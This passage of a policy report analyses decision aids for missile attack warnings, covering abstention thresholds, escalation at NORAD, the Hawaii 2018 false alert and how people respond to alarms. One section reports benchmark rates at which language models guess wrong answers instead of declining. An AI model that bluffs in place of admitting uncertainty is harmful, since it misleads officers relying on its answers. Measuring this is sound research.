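Chow's rule assumes that both kinds of error are equally costly, which is rarely true of attack warnings. Let C again be the cost of acting on a false alarm, B the benefit lost by missing a real attack, and A the cost of declining to give a verdict. The aid should answer "attack" when the probability of an attack is above 1 − A/C, answer "no attack" when it is below A/B, and decline in between. The next table keeps A at 0.1.

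| B | C | "No attack" below | "Attack" above | Verdict at 1% | Verdict at 30% | Verdict at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 90% | No attack | None | Attack |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1% | 90% | None | None | Attack |
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 99.9% | No attack | None | None |

If a miss would do serious harm, the limit for ruling an attack out is lower, and the aid can no longer dismiss an alarm merely because the radar failed to confirm it. The limit for declaring an attack rises if a false alarm would do serious harm. The threshold for acting, p*, always lies between these two limits. As A grows, the limits move closer together, and they meet at p* when A reaches B × C / (B + C). Abstaining is then no longer worthwhile.

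Letting an aid report "inconclusive" does not remove the moral judgement involved in setting a threshold, because somebody still has to choose A, B and C.

### Three messages that must not look alike

An aid can fail to report an attack for three quite different reasons, and people need to respond differently to each.

| Message | Meaning | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Working sensors covered the area, and the probability is below the lower limit | Keep watching |
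| Evidence inconclusive | The inputs are sound, but the probability lies between the limits | Look at the probability and find out when the next evidence is due |
| Sensor or model unreliable | The aid's probability has no meaning | Disregard the score, use other sources and look for the fault |

The line check behind NORAD's alarm of June 1980 used the same message format as an attack warning. The Gettysburg's crew could not tell whether an aircraft was unfriendly or an identification system had failed.

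A single confidence score can cause the same confusion. A score of 50 per cent might come from two good sensors that disagree or from a model receiving meaningless data. A program that reads only the number, as could happen in the automated workflows the Defense Innovation Unit wants, cannot distinguish these cases. The aid should therefore send its status separately from its score, and receiving software should reject any score marked unreliable. A "no attack" message should also expire after a few seconds unless the aid renews it, because a crashed aid could otherwise leave an outdated message on the screen.

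### What happens after an abstention

Chow's fixed penalty for abstaining suits a mail-sorting machine, which can pass an unreadable address to a clerk and delay the letter only a little. In attack warning, abstaining may give a person or a radar time to settle the question, but once time runs out, the interceptor is either fired or left in its launcher, even if the aid has given no verdict.

At the deadline, the cost of abstaining depends on what the crew does next. If the crew holds fire whenever the aid abstains, an abstention has the same effect as a verdict of "no attack". With C at 1 and B at 4, holding fire on the 30 per cent alarm has an expected cost of 1.2, compared with 0.7 for firing, so a cost of 0.1 for abstaining is no longer realistic. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the theory in which the cost of abstaining varies from case to case. A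 designer can use that version to raise A as the deadline approaches.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) studies software that learns which of two treatments to give, and shows that abstaining can protect against outdated data. In its model, a change in conditions carries a full penalty if the software commits to one treatment, but only half if it abstains and the treatment is chosen at random. Officials would not decide at random whether to fire an interceptor, so in a warning system that protection depends on the default they choose.

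Each action needs its own default for when the aid gives no verdict, chosen beforehand because a crew with 15 seconds left cannot debate it. For alerting a duty crew or sending people to shelters, the default should normally be to act. Sheltering is justified by a 0.1 per cent chance of attack, and if events count as inconclusive between 10 and 90 per cent, the chance is at least 100 times that. However, people who shelter repeatedly for false alarms lose working time and may stop responding.

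With interceptors, people have died both when the crew held fire, as on the Stark, and when the crew fired, as on the Vincennes. Holding fire makes sense as the default where civilian aircraft are flying and the object is still far enough away for another look. Firing makes sense when the object is about to hit and is moving faster than any airliner. An enemy who learns the default can exploit it by jamming sensors if ambiguity makes the crew hold fire, or by sending decoys if it makes them shoot. Officials can reduce that risk by keeping the exact conditions secret and changing them, as long as the crews know the current ones.

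The default for retaliation has to be not to launch. Launching by default might deter an enemy who hoped to win by confusing the sensors, but it would also mean that any unresolved fault could start a nuclear war. No inconclusive event comes near the example's 99.9 per cent threshold for retaliation.

The default should be different when the sensor is unreliable than when the evidence is inconclusive. If the evidence is inconclusive, the probability is still usable, and people can compare it with the threshold for each action. If the sensor or model is unreliable, they have only the base rate and other sources. In the example's crisis, the 1 per cent base rate would justify sheltering but not an interceptor, while the base rate in normal times would justify neither. Sabotage or jamming might also explain the failure, so officials need an estimate of how often the equipment fails for innocent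 reasons.

A written default is not enough, because operators can break one, as the operator who shot down flight 752 did after failing to reach his command centre. Crews also need to practise handling a loss of contact, and the launcher can require a code or a second person before it fires. Deciding who should receive an inconclusive warning while there is still time is a separate matter.

### What a confidence score has to mean

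All these limits depend on the aid's probability being right. A score is calibrated if, among all the events that receive it, the share that are attacks equals the score. Calibration alone is not enough, because an aid that gave every event the base rate of attacks would be calibrated but could not distinguish attacks from false alarms.

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the weather that follows. Attacks are so rare that developers have almost no real ones against which to check an aid's high scores. At the normal base rate of one in a million, the sensor in the example would produce a score above 90 per cent about once in 44,000 years. Developers can test the aid on simulated attacks, but its scores will then be calibrated for the simulations. Peck's account of the Defense Innovation Unit's request does not mention calibration.

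Conditions also change in a crisis. Suppose jamming doubles the spread of the sensor's readings and nobody updates the aid. At the crisis base rate, the aid still converts a reading of 4 into a 97 per cent probability of attack, when the correct figure is 7 per cent. If it declares an attack whenever its calculated probability exceeds an upper limit of 90 per cent, it would do so for about one in 30 harmless events, compared with one in 9,000 before the jamming.

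A model may not lower its confidence on its own when its data get worse. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested this with Google's Gemini by removing two-thirds of the frames from videos, and the model's confidence changed only modestly. A designer should therefore set a rule that caps the aid's confidence when sensor data are missing.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows which changes can be corrected for. In its experiments, a virtual assistant received some requests it could not handle. When these rose to 30 per cent of the total, only 75 per cent of the answers that the old abstention rule accepted were right. Correcting for the new proportion restored this to 93.5 per cent, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. Such a shift resembles a change in the base rate, and officials who know the new rate can enter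 it into a warning aid by hand.

A change in what the same input means was much harder to handle. A 5 per cent shift required newly labelled examples to correct and roughly halved the number of answers the system gave. At 10 per cent, the recalibrated system abstained on every case. Monitoring was also slow. With 2,000 test cases, it detected a 2.5 per cent shift only 11.3 per cent of the time. A warning crew that handles a few ambiguous events a day would need more than a year to collect 2,000 cases.

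### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

As another safeguard, the aid can measure an input's distance from the training data and abstain if it is too far. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* describes work by Heng and Soh (2025), who combined this distance with the model's own scores and found that abstention became more robust when the inputs changed.

No method can guarantee good answers after an arbitrary change in the data. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee requires either assumptions about the change or permission to abstain. Researchers have studied software that rejects individual inputs and software that rejects the entire data stream. These correspond roughly to "inconclusive" and "model unreliable", and a warning aid needs both. But a system that can always abstain may meet its guarantee by giving no answers when people need them most.

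Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error. The test data at NORAD in 1979 simulated a Soviet attack, so an aid trained on simulated attacks would have classified them as familiar. A real nuclear attack would probably look unlike anything in the training data. When data are unfamiliar, the aid should report that its model does not apply and show people the sensor data. It must never report "no attack" because the data are unfamiliar.

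Even when the scores are recalibrated, the model may abstain on the wrong cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested cancer detection on images from a hospital system that had not supplied the training data. As conditions moved further from the training data, models became "over-confidently wrong" because the cases they answered were no longer the easy ones. A common recalibration method made the scores more accurate on average but did not fix this problem. Combining several models helped more because it changed which cases ranked as most certain.

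### What conformal prediction guarantees

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines two measures for a system that may abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A useless warning aid can score well on both. In normal times, an aid that always answered "no attack" would have full coverage and a selective risk of one in a million, yet it would miss every attack. So the designer has to limit misses and false alarms separately.

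Conformal prediction sets such limits without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. Suppose developers have readings from 99 past attacks and set the alarm threshold at the lowest. If the next attack is drawn from the same source, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. Its chance of having the lowest reading, and so of being missed, is at most 1 per cent. With n past attacks, the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee without raising an alarm for every reading is 1/(n + 1).

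Developers have no real examples of nuclear attack to use, so n is zero. They can use 99 simulated attacks instead, but the guarantee then covers only the next simulated attack. Records of harmless events are plentiful, so the method can limit false alarms if future events resemble the recorded ones. The guarantee holds on average over many events and does not establish that any particular alarm is real.

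*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the approach to selective risk, the error rate among the answers the aid still gives. This rate is harder to control because raising the confidence limit does not always lower it. The paper's bound depends on how stable the chosen limit is when the data change slightly. *SHIFT-JEV* is designed to keep selective risk below a set level as conditions change, but it relies on batches of correctly labelled examples that may arrive after each change. During a missile attack, the correct label may not be available until the warhead lands, which is too late to adjust the aid.

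### Learning to defer

Software can learn to hand over cases that a person is more likely to get right, instead of abstaining at a fixed limit, an approach called learning to defer. In the 30 per cent case, the aid's best guess, "no attack", has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If a duty crew is right nine times in 10 on such cases, the aid should defer to it. If exhaustion reduces that to seven in 10, deferring uses up time without improving accuracy.

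Training cannot easily minimise the number of wrong decisions, so it minimises a mathematical substitute. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) examines when minimising the substitute also minimises wrong decisions. Some guarantees require that the input fully determines the right answer, which an ambiguous warning does not. Others hold for any distribution of data but still depend on training examples that show how good the experts are.

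*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested software that learns whom to defer to, using three groups of people who had labelled images. The researchers made each group reliable on only some categories, and the software learned to send images to the groups that suited them. A warning aid could learn in the same way which analysts best recognise solar glare, because glare is common. Attacks are too rare to provide the same feedback about who recognises them.

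Most research also treats people's reliability as constant. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, drop this assumption because fatigue and bias change how well people perform. Their software uses a person's recent record to decide whether to hand over a case. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, it adapted to changes in reliability better than earlier methods did. A duty crew's recent record would consist of harmless events and drills, which don't show how the crew would perform in the first minutes of a war.

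### How often general models guess

Language models might summarise intelligence or answer an officer's questions during a warning, so it matters whether they say when they don't know something. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and allows them to decline. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

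| Model | Maker | Guessing rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November 2026 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A rate of 50 per cent does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's scores imply that it answered about 65 per cent of the questions correctly and about 17 per cent wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent correctly and only about 5 per cent wrongly.

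Guessing does not fall steadily as models improve. On an earlier version of the test, the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It then rose with GPT-6.2 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon has more knowledge than Argon but guesses more often when it lacks the answer. A routine update could therefore change how often an aid abstains, even if it made the aid more capable.

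The test is only indirect evidence about attack warning. Its questions test a model's recall in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, whereas a warning aid has to interpret noisy data under a deadline, possibly while an enemy is trying to deceive it. Specialised detection software may also behave quite differently from a general language model. Developers can instruct or train a model to abstain more often.

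The scoring is also more lenient than a warning system's would be. A right answer raises a model's net score by as much as a wrong answer lowers it, and declining leaves the score unchanged. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure, which in Chow's terms means A is 0.5. A model tuned to do well on this test would answer many questions that an aid with A at 0.1 should decline to answer.

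## Passing the warning to people who can decide

If an aid does not give a verdict on a warning, it has to escalate the warning, which means passing it to people with more authority or more information. These are often different people. A general can put bombers on alert, but the crew at the radar site knows whether the radar was working normally that morning. A good procedure therefore puts the people who have the authority in contact with those who have the information.

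### The NORAD conferences

In the 1970s and 1980s, American officers assessed missile warnings in up to three conferences, each more senior than the last. The table combines descriptions from Hart and Goldwater and from Marsh.

| Conference | Who joined | Trigger | What it could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre | Any sign of a threat, or ambiguous data | Nothing; it evaluated the data |
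| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | NORAD's commander judged a threat possible | Early steps to help forces survive, such as preparing bombers for take-off |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | The threat persisted and, in Marsh's account, NORAD had high confidence in it | Retaliation, if the president chose it |

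When a sensor reported a launch, the Pentagon opened the display conference while NORAD's command director called the sensor sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. Operators of the Pave Paws radars also passed on how confident they were in their reports.

Few alarms reached the higher-level conferences. Marsh reports that between 1977 and 1983 there were 999 display conferences on possible threats, six threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences. Barrett and colleagues place the 1983 Soviet alarm at roughly the level of a threat assessment conference, and the 1995 Russian alarm at the level of a missile attack conference.

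The false alarm of 3 June 1980 showed that escalating a warning can itself cause trouble. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timings. Strategic Air Command alerted its bomber crews in less than two minutes, but the Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference only when the Pentagon's own display showed missiles, 12 minutes after the first false reading. The officer later raised it to a threat assessment conference, which led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post.

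In Brown's account, the officer escalated after the display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Hart and Goldwater write that the purpose of escalating was to end the incident. If they are right, a call meant to calm people led to an aircraft taking off. A procedure should therefore separate bringing people into a call from ordering any action.

The duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start, but the bomber crews stayed on alert for about half an hour. After the June alarms, the command centres kept special voice circuits open at all times so that officers could identify false displays quickly.

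### Releasing and cancelling a report

Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, which Hayes quotes, requires crews handling theatre warnings to release each report with two separate actions in peacetime. The site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis.

Hayes warns readers not to confuse this procedure with the two-person rule. The same operator can take both actions, so the procedure guards against a slip of the hand but not a mistaken belief. Pressing a button again takes perhaps a second, which might matter to a crew releasing hundreds of reports a day. For a single report, that delay is a poor reason to drop the check just when people are most rushed.

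The crew also reports by voice. It opens a conference line, tells listeners to stand by for a missile launch report, and states whether there was one launch or several and from which country. For some theatres, it also names the areas at risk. The crew then polls the listeners. If one does not reply, the crew says "Nothing Heard" and carries on, and someone normally passes the report to that listener over a direct line. Under the instruction, crews should expect some listeners not to reply during real events. The Missile Warning Center, which verifies theatre reports, follows with a summary and a final poll. If the center cannot join, the crew that made the first report takes over.

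The crew must cancel a false report over the same data and voice channels. If a fault keeps producing false reports, the crew must stop them, switching off its own transmission equipment if necessary.

Switching off a faulty source can leave crews with less information. After the second false alarm of June 1980, NORAD moved to a backup computer with different hardware and software. All the command centres then received the same information, but NORAD lost some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. Under the 2011 instruction, crews must report any loss of capability likely to last more than two minutes, along with its cause and the expected time of repair. An aid could send that report automatically. Where possible, crews should have another source running before they switch off the faulty one, since a real attack could follow the bad data.

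### Triggers, capacity and silence

The trigger for each level should match what people at that level can order. In the numerical example, in normal times, a duty crew should check any reading above 2.6, and officials who can send people to shelters should hear of any reading above 3.7. The crew gets about five false alarms a year and the officials about one a decade. At the crisis base rate of 1 per cent, the triggers fall to 0.3 and 1.4. The crew then gets about one false alarm a day and the officials one every five days, although many officials may never have handled one.

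Each level also needs enough people. Suppose that a team takes 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the figure Barrett and colleagues consider most likely. If alarms arrive at random and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait before the team can start on a new one is

y × u / (1 − u)

where y is the average time to resolve an alarm and u is the share of the time that the team is busy. At NORAD's 1983 rate of about five possible threats a week, the wait is negligible. In a war with 300 launches a day, one team would be busy 73 per cent of the time and the average wait would be more than nine minutes. At 380 launches a day it would be 42 minutes, longer than an ICBM's flight.

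Salvos lengthen the queue because the launches come all at once. An aid can shorten the queue by grouping each salvo's missiles into a single event, and can put the most dangerous possibilities first. Adding a second team would help more than making the software slightly faster.

Every call needs a time limit and a named deputy in case nobody answers. If each of three officials answers within 30 seconds 90 per cent of the time, at least one will answer 99.9 per cent of the time, provided that no single fault cuts off all three. Calling all three at once takes at most 30 seconds, compared with up to 90 seconds if they are called in turn, but the procedure must then state who is in charge if more than one answers.

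Authority to assess the attack must also pass to someone else if the person who holds it cannot act. Under the 2011 instruction, NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, and regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas. If the appropriate commander cannot make the assessment, the head of Strategic Command takes it over. A decision aid should never treat a lack of response as permission to take a step that people cannot undo.

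### Who may stand the alarm down

People should cancel each action separately. In the example crisis, a radar that fails to confirm the alarm lowers the probability of an attack from 30 to 1 per cent. That is low enough to cancel the interceptor, but sheltering is worthwhile above 0.1 per cent. A general all-clear then would bring people out of the shelters too early.

NORAD's commander ended the display conferences, and the Pentagon's duty officer ended the threat assessment conference of 3 June 1980. Strategic Air Command stood its crews down a minute later. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the commander who judges whether the country is under attack should not also control the response, because the two judgements involve different considerations and both would be made under extreme pressure. The senators found no one who disagreed, but acknowledged that the question had received little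 or no formal study.

In this arrangement, the people who control the response can pause their own actions at any time, but only the assessor can cancel the warning. This is useful in a decision aid because a pause by one unit does not lead everyone else to think that the danger is over.

### Dividing up 25 minutes

Suppose an ICBM takes 29 minutes to arrive and the first alert comes four minutes after launch, leaving 25 minutes. The table divides those 25 minutes using invented times. A radar report is due eight minutes after the alert, and the last two minutes are for carrying out a response.

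| Step | Minutes without an aid | Minutes with an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which sensors reported and whether they are working | 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Duty officers confer | 2 to 4 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Bring senior officers into the call | 4 to 7 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Wait for the radar | 7 to 8 | 3.5 to 8 |
| Match the radar track to the satellite report | 8 to 10 | 8 to 8.5 |
| Senior officers assess the threat | 10 to 13 | 8.5 to 11.5 |
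| Connect and brief the president | 13 to 17 | 11.5 to 14.5 |
| The president decides | 17 to 23 | 14.5 to 23 |
| Carry out the response | 23 to 25 | 23 to 25 |

The aid removes six minutes of work, but the president gains only two and a half, because the three and a half minutes saved before the radar report are spent waiting for it. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to speed up the confirmation of threats by combining data from several sensors. That would save time after the radar reports, but the radar still could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. If the senior officers then spend two minutes asking why the aid gave a particular score, the president gains only 30 seconds.

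Staff can connect the president while they wait for the radar to confirm the warning. If the connection takes two of the three minutes set aside for connecting and briefing, the president has 10.5 minutes to decide instead of 8.5. But the radar would fail to confirm about seven in 10 of the crisis alarms, so most of these calls would turn out to be unnecessary, as would nearly all of those made in normal times. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

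Skipping the wait altogether is worse. In Marsh's schedule for an ICBM attack, waiting for a slow second sensor cuts the president's time from 20.5 minutes to 17.5. A president who did not wait would gain three minutes but would have only a low-confidence assessment.

### What the message should contain

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned William Odom as the false alarm off Oregon began. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". A good message would help its recipient decide how to use the time left. The table gives an invented message for the crisis alarm in the example.

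| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | Heat from one to three rising missiles |
| Sensor | One infrared satellite, working normally |
| Missing evidence | No second satellite in view; the missiles are still below the radar's horizon |
| Other explanations | Test or space launch (no notice on file), or sunlight on cloud |
| Next evidence | Radar report due in eight minutes |
| Decisions | Shelter now; the interceptor can wait for the radar if the missiles will still be in reach; the evidence does not justify retaliation |

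The warning should give the number of missiles as a range. Marsh notes that four or five missiles can look like 30 when there is debris around them, and that one launch can appear as two if a satellite and a radar place it in different positions. The warning should list only explanations that fit the data and that somebody can check. For example, "No notice on file" gives an officer a reason to telephone and ask, which might have helped in 1995, when Norway's notice had reached Moscow but not the radar crew.

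The voice report in the 2011 instruction has no place for the sensor, the missing evidence or other explanations. This is adequate for troops who only need to take cover. The instruction also tells the Missile Warning Center to give theatre users a "worst case", which is also adequate for taking cover but would be dangerous higher up the chain of command. If each of three levels doubled the odds of an attack to be on the safe side, a 30 per cent probability would reach the top as 77 per cent.

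Strategic reports are supposed to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks relying on them to be so is often misleading, if not delusional, because real information is usually degraded. If crews can't express doubt in a report, that doubt won't reach the people who need to know about it.

### A bare alarm, a grade or a probability

The next table shows how much a recipient learns from each form of warning in the numerical example.

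| Warning | Reading | Chance of attack in a crisis | Chance of attack in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Alarm" | Above 2 | 30% | 1 in 23,000 |
| "Low" | 2 to 3 | 6% | 1 in 157,000 |
| "Medium" | 3 to 4 | 72% | 1 in 3,900 |
| "High" | Above 4 | 99.4% | 1 in 64 |
| A probability | Exactly 3 | 36% | 1 in 18,000 |

A bare alarm is the quickest to send and understand, and it is enough when only one action is possible. But during the crisis it could mean anything from a 1 per cent chance of attack to near certainty, so it is a poor basis for choosing between several actions.

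Confidence grades work well when everyone knows what each one triggers. *3/6 June False Indications* reports that after the alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command would not alert its bombers until NORAD reported medium or high confidence or the sensors' own data arrived directly. An officer can also say "medium" over a bad telephone line and be understood. But the same grade means different things at different times, since a "high" warning is almost certainly right in the crisis and almost certainly wrong in normal times. The boundaries between grades also need to fall where the right action changes. In the crisis, a reading of 2.9 is graded "low" even though it is strong enough to justify firing an interceptor.

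The wording of a report can mislead. On 6 June 1980, when NORAD reported "no confidence" in the displays, it meant that it thought they were false, but a listener could have concluded that NORAD could not tell whether they were true or false.

If a warning gives the probability of an attack, each recipient can compare it with the threshold for their own action. The probability has to be calibrated, and the message should state the base rate behind it, because a commander may otherwise adjust for the crisis when the probability already accounts for it. The best message probably gives a grade for each action, with the probability and base rate underneath. Experiments are needed to test how people respond to these formats under pressure.

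### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On 13 January 2018 a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency played a recording to the officers starting the day shift, as a surprise drill. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill". One officer later stated that they had heard only that sentence and believed the attack was real. At 8:07 this officer selected the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives this timeline, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) established. The FCC could not interview the officer, so it could not fully assess the officer's explanation.

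The confirmation prompt required a second action from the same person, like the military's two-action release. If the officer's account is true, the prompt could not have stopped the false alert, because anyone who believes an attack is real will confirm the alert. It also used the same words for tests and live alerts. The other officers on duty knew it was an exercise, and McGinnis (2018) argues in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that requiring one of them to sign off would have prevented the mistake. The FCC recommended dropping "This is not a drill" from drills, according to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

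Phone companies and most broadcasters received the alert within seconds and passed it on. It told people to take shelter at once from an incoming ballistic missile. The correction went out over the same systems 38 minutes later, after a real ICBM would have landed.

| Time | What the agency was doing | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:09 | Discovering the mistake and telling the governor | 2 |
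| 8:09 to 8:27 | Telephoning officials and broadcasters, and posting on social media | 18 |
| 8:27 to 8:31 | Choosing a type of message and consulting the federal emergency agency | 4 |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | Writing and sending the correction | 14 |

The agency took only two of the 38 minutes to find out that the alert was false. At 8:12 it used its software to cancel the alert, but the cancellation only told equipment to stop repeating the message. It did not send an all-clear or remove the warning from anyone's phone. Calls from the public jammed the agency's telephone lines. Its first public denial, on social media, came 13 minutes after the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False Alert*. The governor shared it four minutes later. He could not post anything sooner because he did not know his Twitter password.

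The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert. At 8:10 its director told US Pacific Command that there was no missile, which the command already knew. If the agency had written a correction in advance and needed only a second officer's approval, it could probably have sent the correction by 8:12. It has since prepared a correction template and now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. The military's 2011 theatre procedure already provided for sending a cancellation over the same channels as the original report, an essential feature that Hawaii lacked.

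A decision aid should keep a list of every person and program that received an alarm, send any correction to all of them and show who has not acknowledged it. Corrections need the same authentication as alarms, because an enemy could send a false correction to bring people out of shelters during an attack. Crews should practise sending corrections as often as alarms.

### Sharing procedures with adversaries

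If the other side's officers have seen forces going on alert, a correction may need to reach them too. Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states share their warning procedures with one another. He calls this a minimum starting point for meeting an obligation, under the laws of armed conflict, to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war. The terms in the 2011 instruction are unfamiliar to America's adversaries and, in many respects, to its allies, so officers in different countries have no common vocabulary for discussing a false alarm. Hayes also fears that an error in one region could now spread through a centralised American system within seconds. In the 1980s, experts hoped that loosely connected regional commands would contain such errors.

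Sharing alert procedures with the other side could prevent some misreadings. A Soviet officer who saw American bombers start their engines in June 1980 would have had less reason for alarm if he had known that crews did this even when the warning data were ambiguous.

An enemy who knew a warning procedure's time limits and defaults could plan an attack around them, and a government might publish a procedure that was out of date or deliberately misleading. States could reduce the first risk by keeping those details secret while still sharing the definitions of their terms, what each visible alert step means and a standard notice that an alarm was false. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1976, when they reached an agreement on "NUCFLASH" messages, which concern incidents that could lead to nuclear war.

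## How people respond to alarms and machine advice

Passing a warning to a person makes the system safer only if that person catches some of the aid's mistakes. In the earlier inequality for human review, c was the share of false alarms that a reviewer would catch, and the example assumed c was half. Experiments on alarms and AI advice give some idea of how large c really is, and show that it depends partly on how the aid has performed before.

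### Responding to alarms and trusting silence

People who work with an alarm have to act when it sounds, which researchers call compliance, and get on with other work while it is silent, which they call reliance. In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and misses should weaken only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The study began as a US Army-funded technical report and later appeared in the journal *Human Factors*. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid. The others had a spoken alarm and knew in advance whether it would make mistakes and, if so, what kind.

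| Alarm | Its record over 80 trials | d′ of student and alarm together | Response time when a failure set off the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.03 | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 correct alarms | 3.20 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 correct alarms, 32 false ones | 2.04 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 correct alarms, 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.37 seconds |

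The students rejected 65 per cent of the false alarms and caught 95 per cent of the failures that the other alarm missed. Those are high values of c, but the students could read the gauge for themselves and had at least 18 seconds to answer. Even so, students with the alarm prone to false alarms were worse at spotting failures than students with no alarm.

The alarm that gave false alarms also made the students steer worse while it was silent. It never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they kept checking. False alarms thus weakened both compliance and reliance, whereas misses weakened only reliance. One possible reason is that a false alarm is easier to notice than a miss. Each group had only eight students, but a later experiment with 60 students found the same asymmetry even when feedback made both kinds of error equally obvious.

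In that later experiment, students searched blurred images for the digit 3 with the help of a cue that was usually right. The better cues had a d′ of about 3.0 on their own. The students reached about 1.2 without a cue and 2.3 with one, so they would have done better to follow the cue every time. Optimally combining the cue with what they saw would have raised their d′ to about 3.3.

Wiczorek and Meyer write in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* that operators often rely too little on alarm systems, so person and machine together perform worse than the machine alone. They suggest that operators may be overconfident in their own abilities, trust the machine too little, or both. Designers therefore can't assume that adding a human reviewer will make a system more accurate.

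### Fewer alarms or more grades

Grading alarms by how likely they are to be real can help people decide which ones to act on. In a peer-reviewed experiment, 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked 100 containers for faults. One version of the system gave the same red alarm for every container it flagged. The other flagged the same containers but divided them into 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, 14 of which were real.

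When people could not inspect the containers, those with a single-level alarm acted on 67 per cent of its alarms. Those with a two-level alarm acted on 99 per cent of the red alarms and 31 per cent of the amber warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. When people could inspect the containers, both groups made equally few mistakes. But those with the single-level alarm inspected almost everything it flagged, while those with the two-level alarm often acted on red alarms without inspecting the containers and completed more of their orders.

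A follow-up with 59 participants complicated this result. The best system was a single alarm with a higher threshold. It missed more of the faulty containers, but people acted on nearly every alarm, so fewer faulty containers got past the person and the machine together. A system with three grades of alert came second. Most of its users ignored the lowest grade, and half treated the middle grade like a full alarm. Colcombe, who studied cockpit displays of nearby air traffic, also found that graded alerts did not make up for the harm done by a lower threshold.

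People in these experiments commonly respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real, which would explain both results. When fewer than about four in 10 alarms are real, more people ignore nearly all of them. The table applies the first, simpler pattern to the sensor in the numerical example, at the crisis base rate of 1 per cent.

| Alarm threshold | Attacks that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real | Attacks that people act on |
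|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 86% | 73% |
| 4 | 50% | 99.4% | 50% |

The lowest alarm threshold detects the most attacks, but it also leads people to act on the fewest of them. A designer who chooses a threshold by weighing the harm from missed attacks against the harm from false alarms assumes that people will respond to every alarm. If they won't, the designer has to set the threshold higher.

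Military crews may behave differently from students who earn a few cents for each correct decision. Standing orders, like those that sent bomber crews to their aircraft in June 1980, can keep crews complying when the steps are minor and reversible. Such orders are much less useful with the public, who can ignore a warning.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The best evidence from real attacks is a peer-reviewed study of Ukraine's air-raid alerts. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used location data from 17 million mobile devices to see how people moved after more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022. People moved quickly at first, but by July their response was much weaker.

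The data don't support the possibility that people were sheltering in ways that involved less movement. The phones' altitude readings showed people going underground after alerts in the early months, but almost no change in altitude after later alerts. The response also fell among people who were away from home or already travelling, who could not have sheltered in an inner room of their home.

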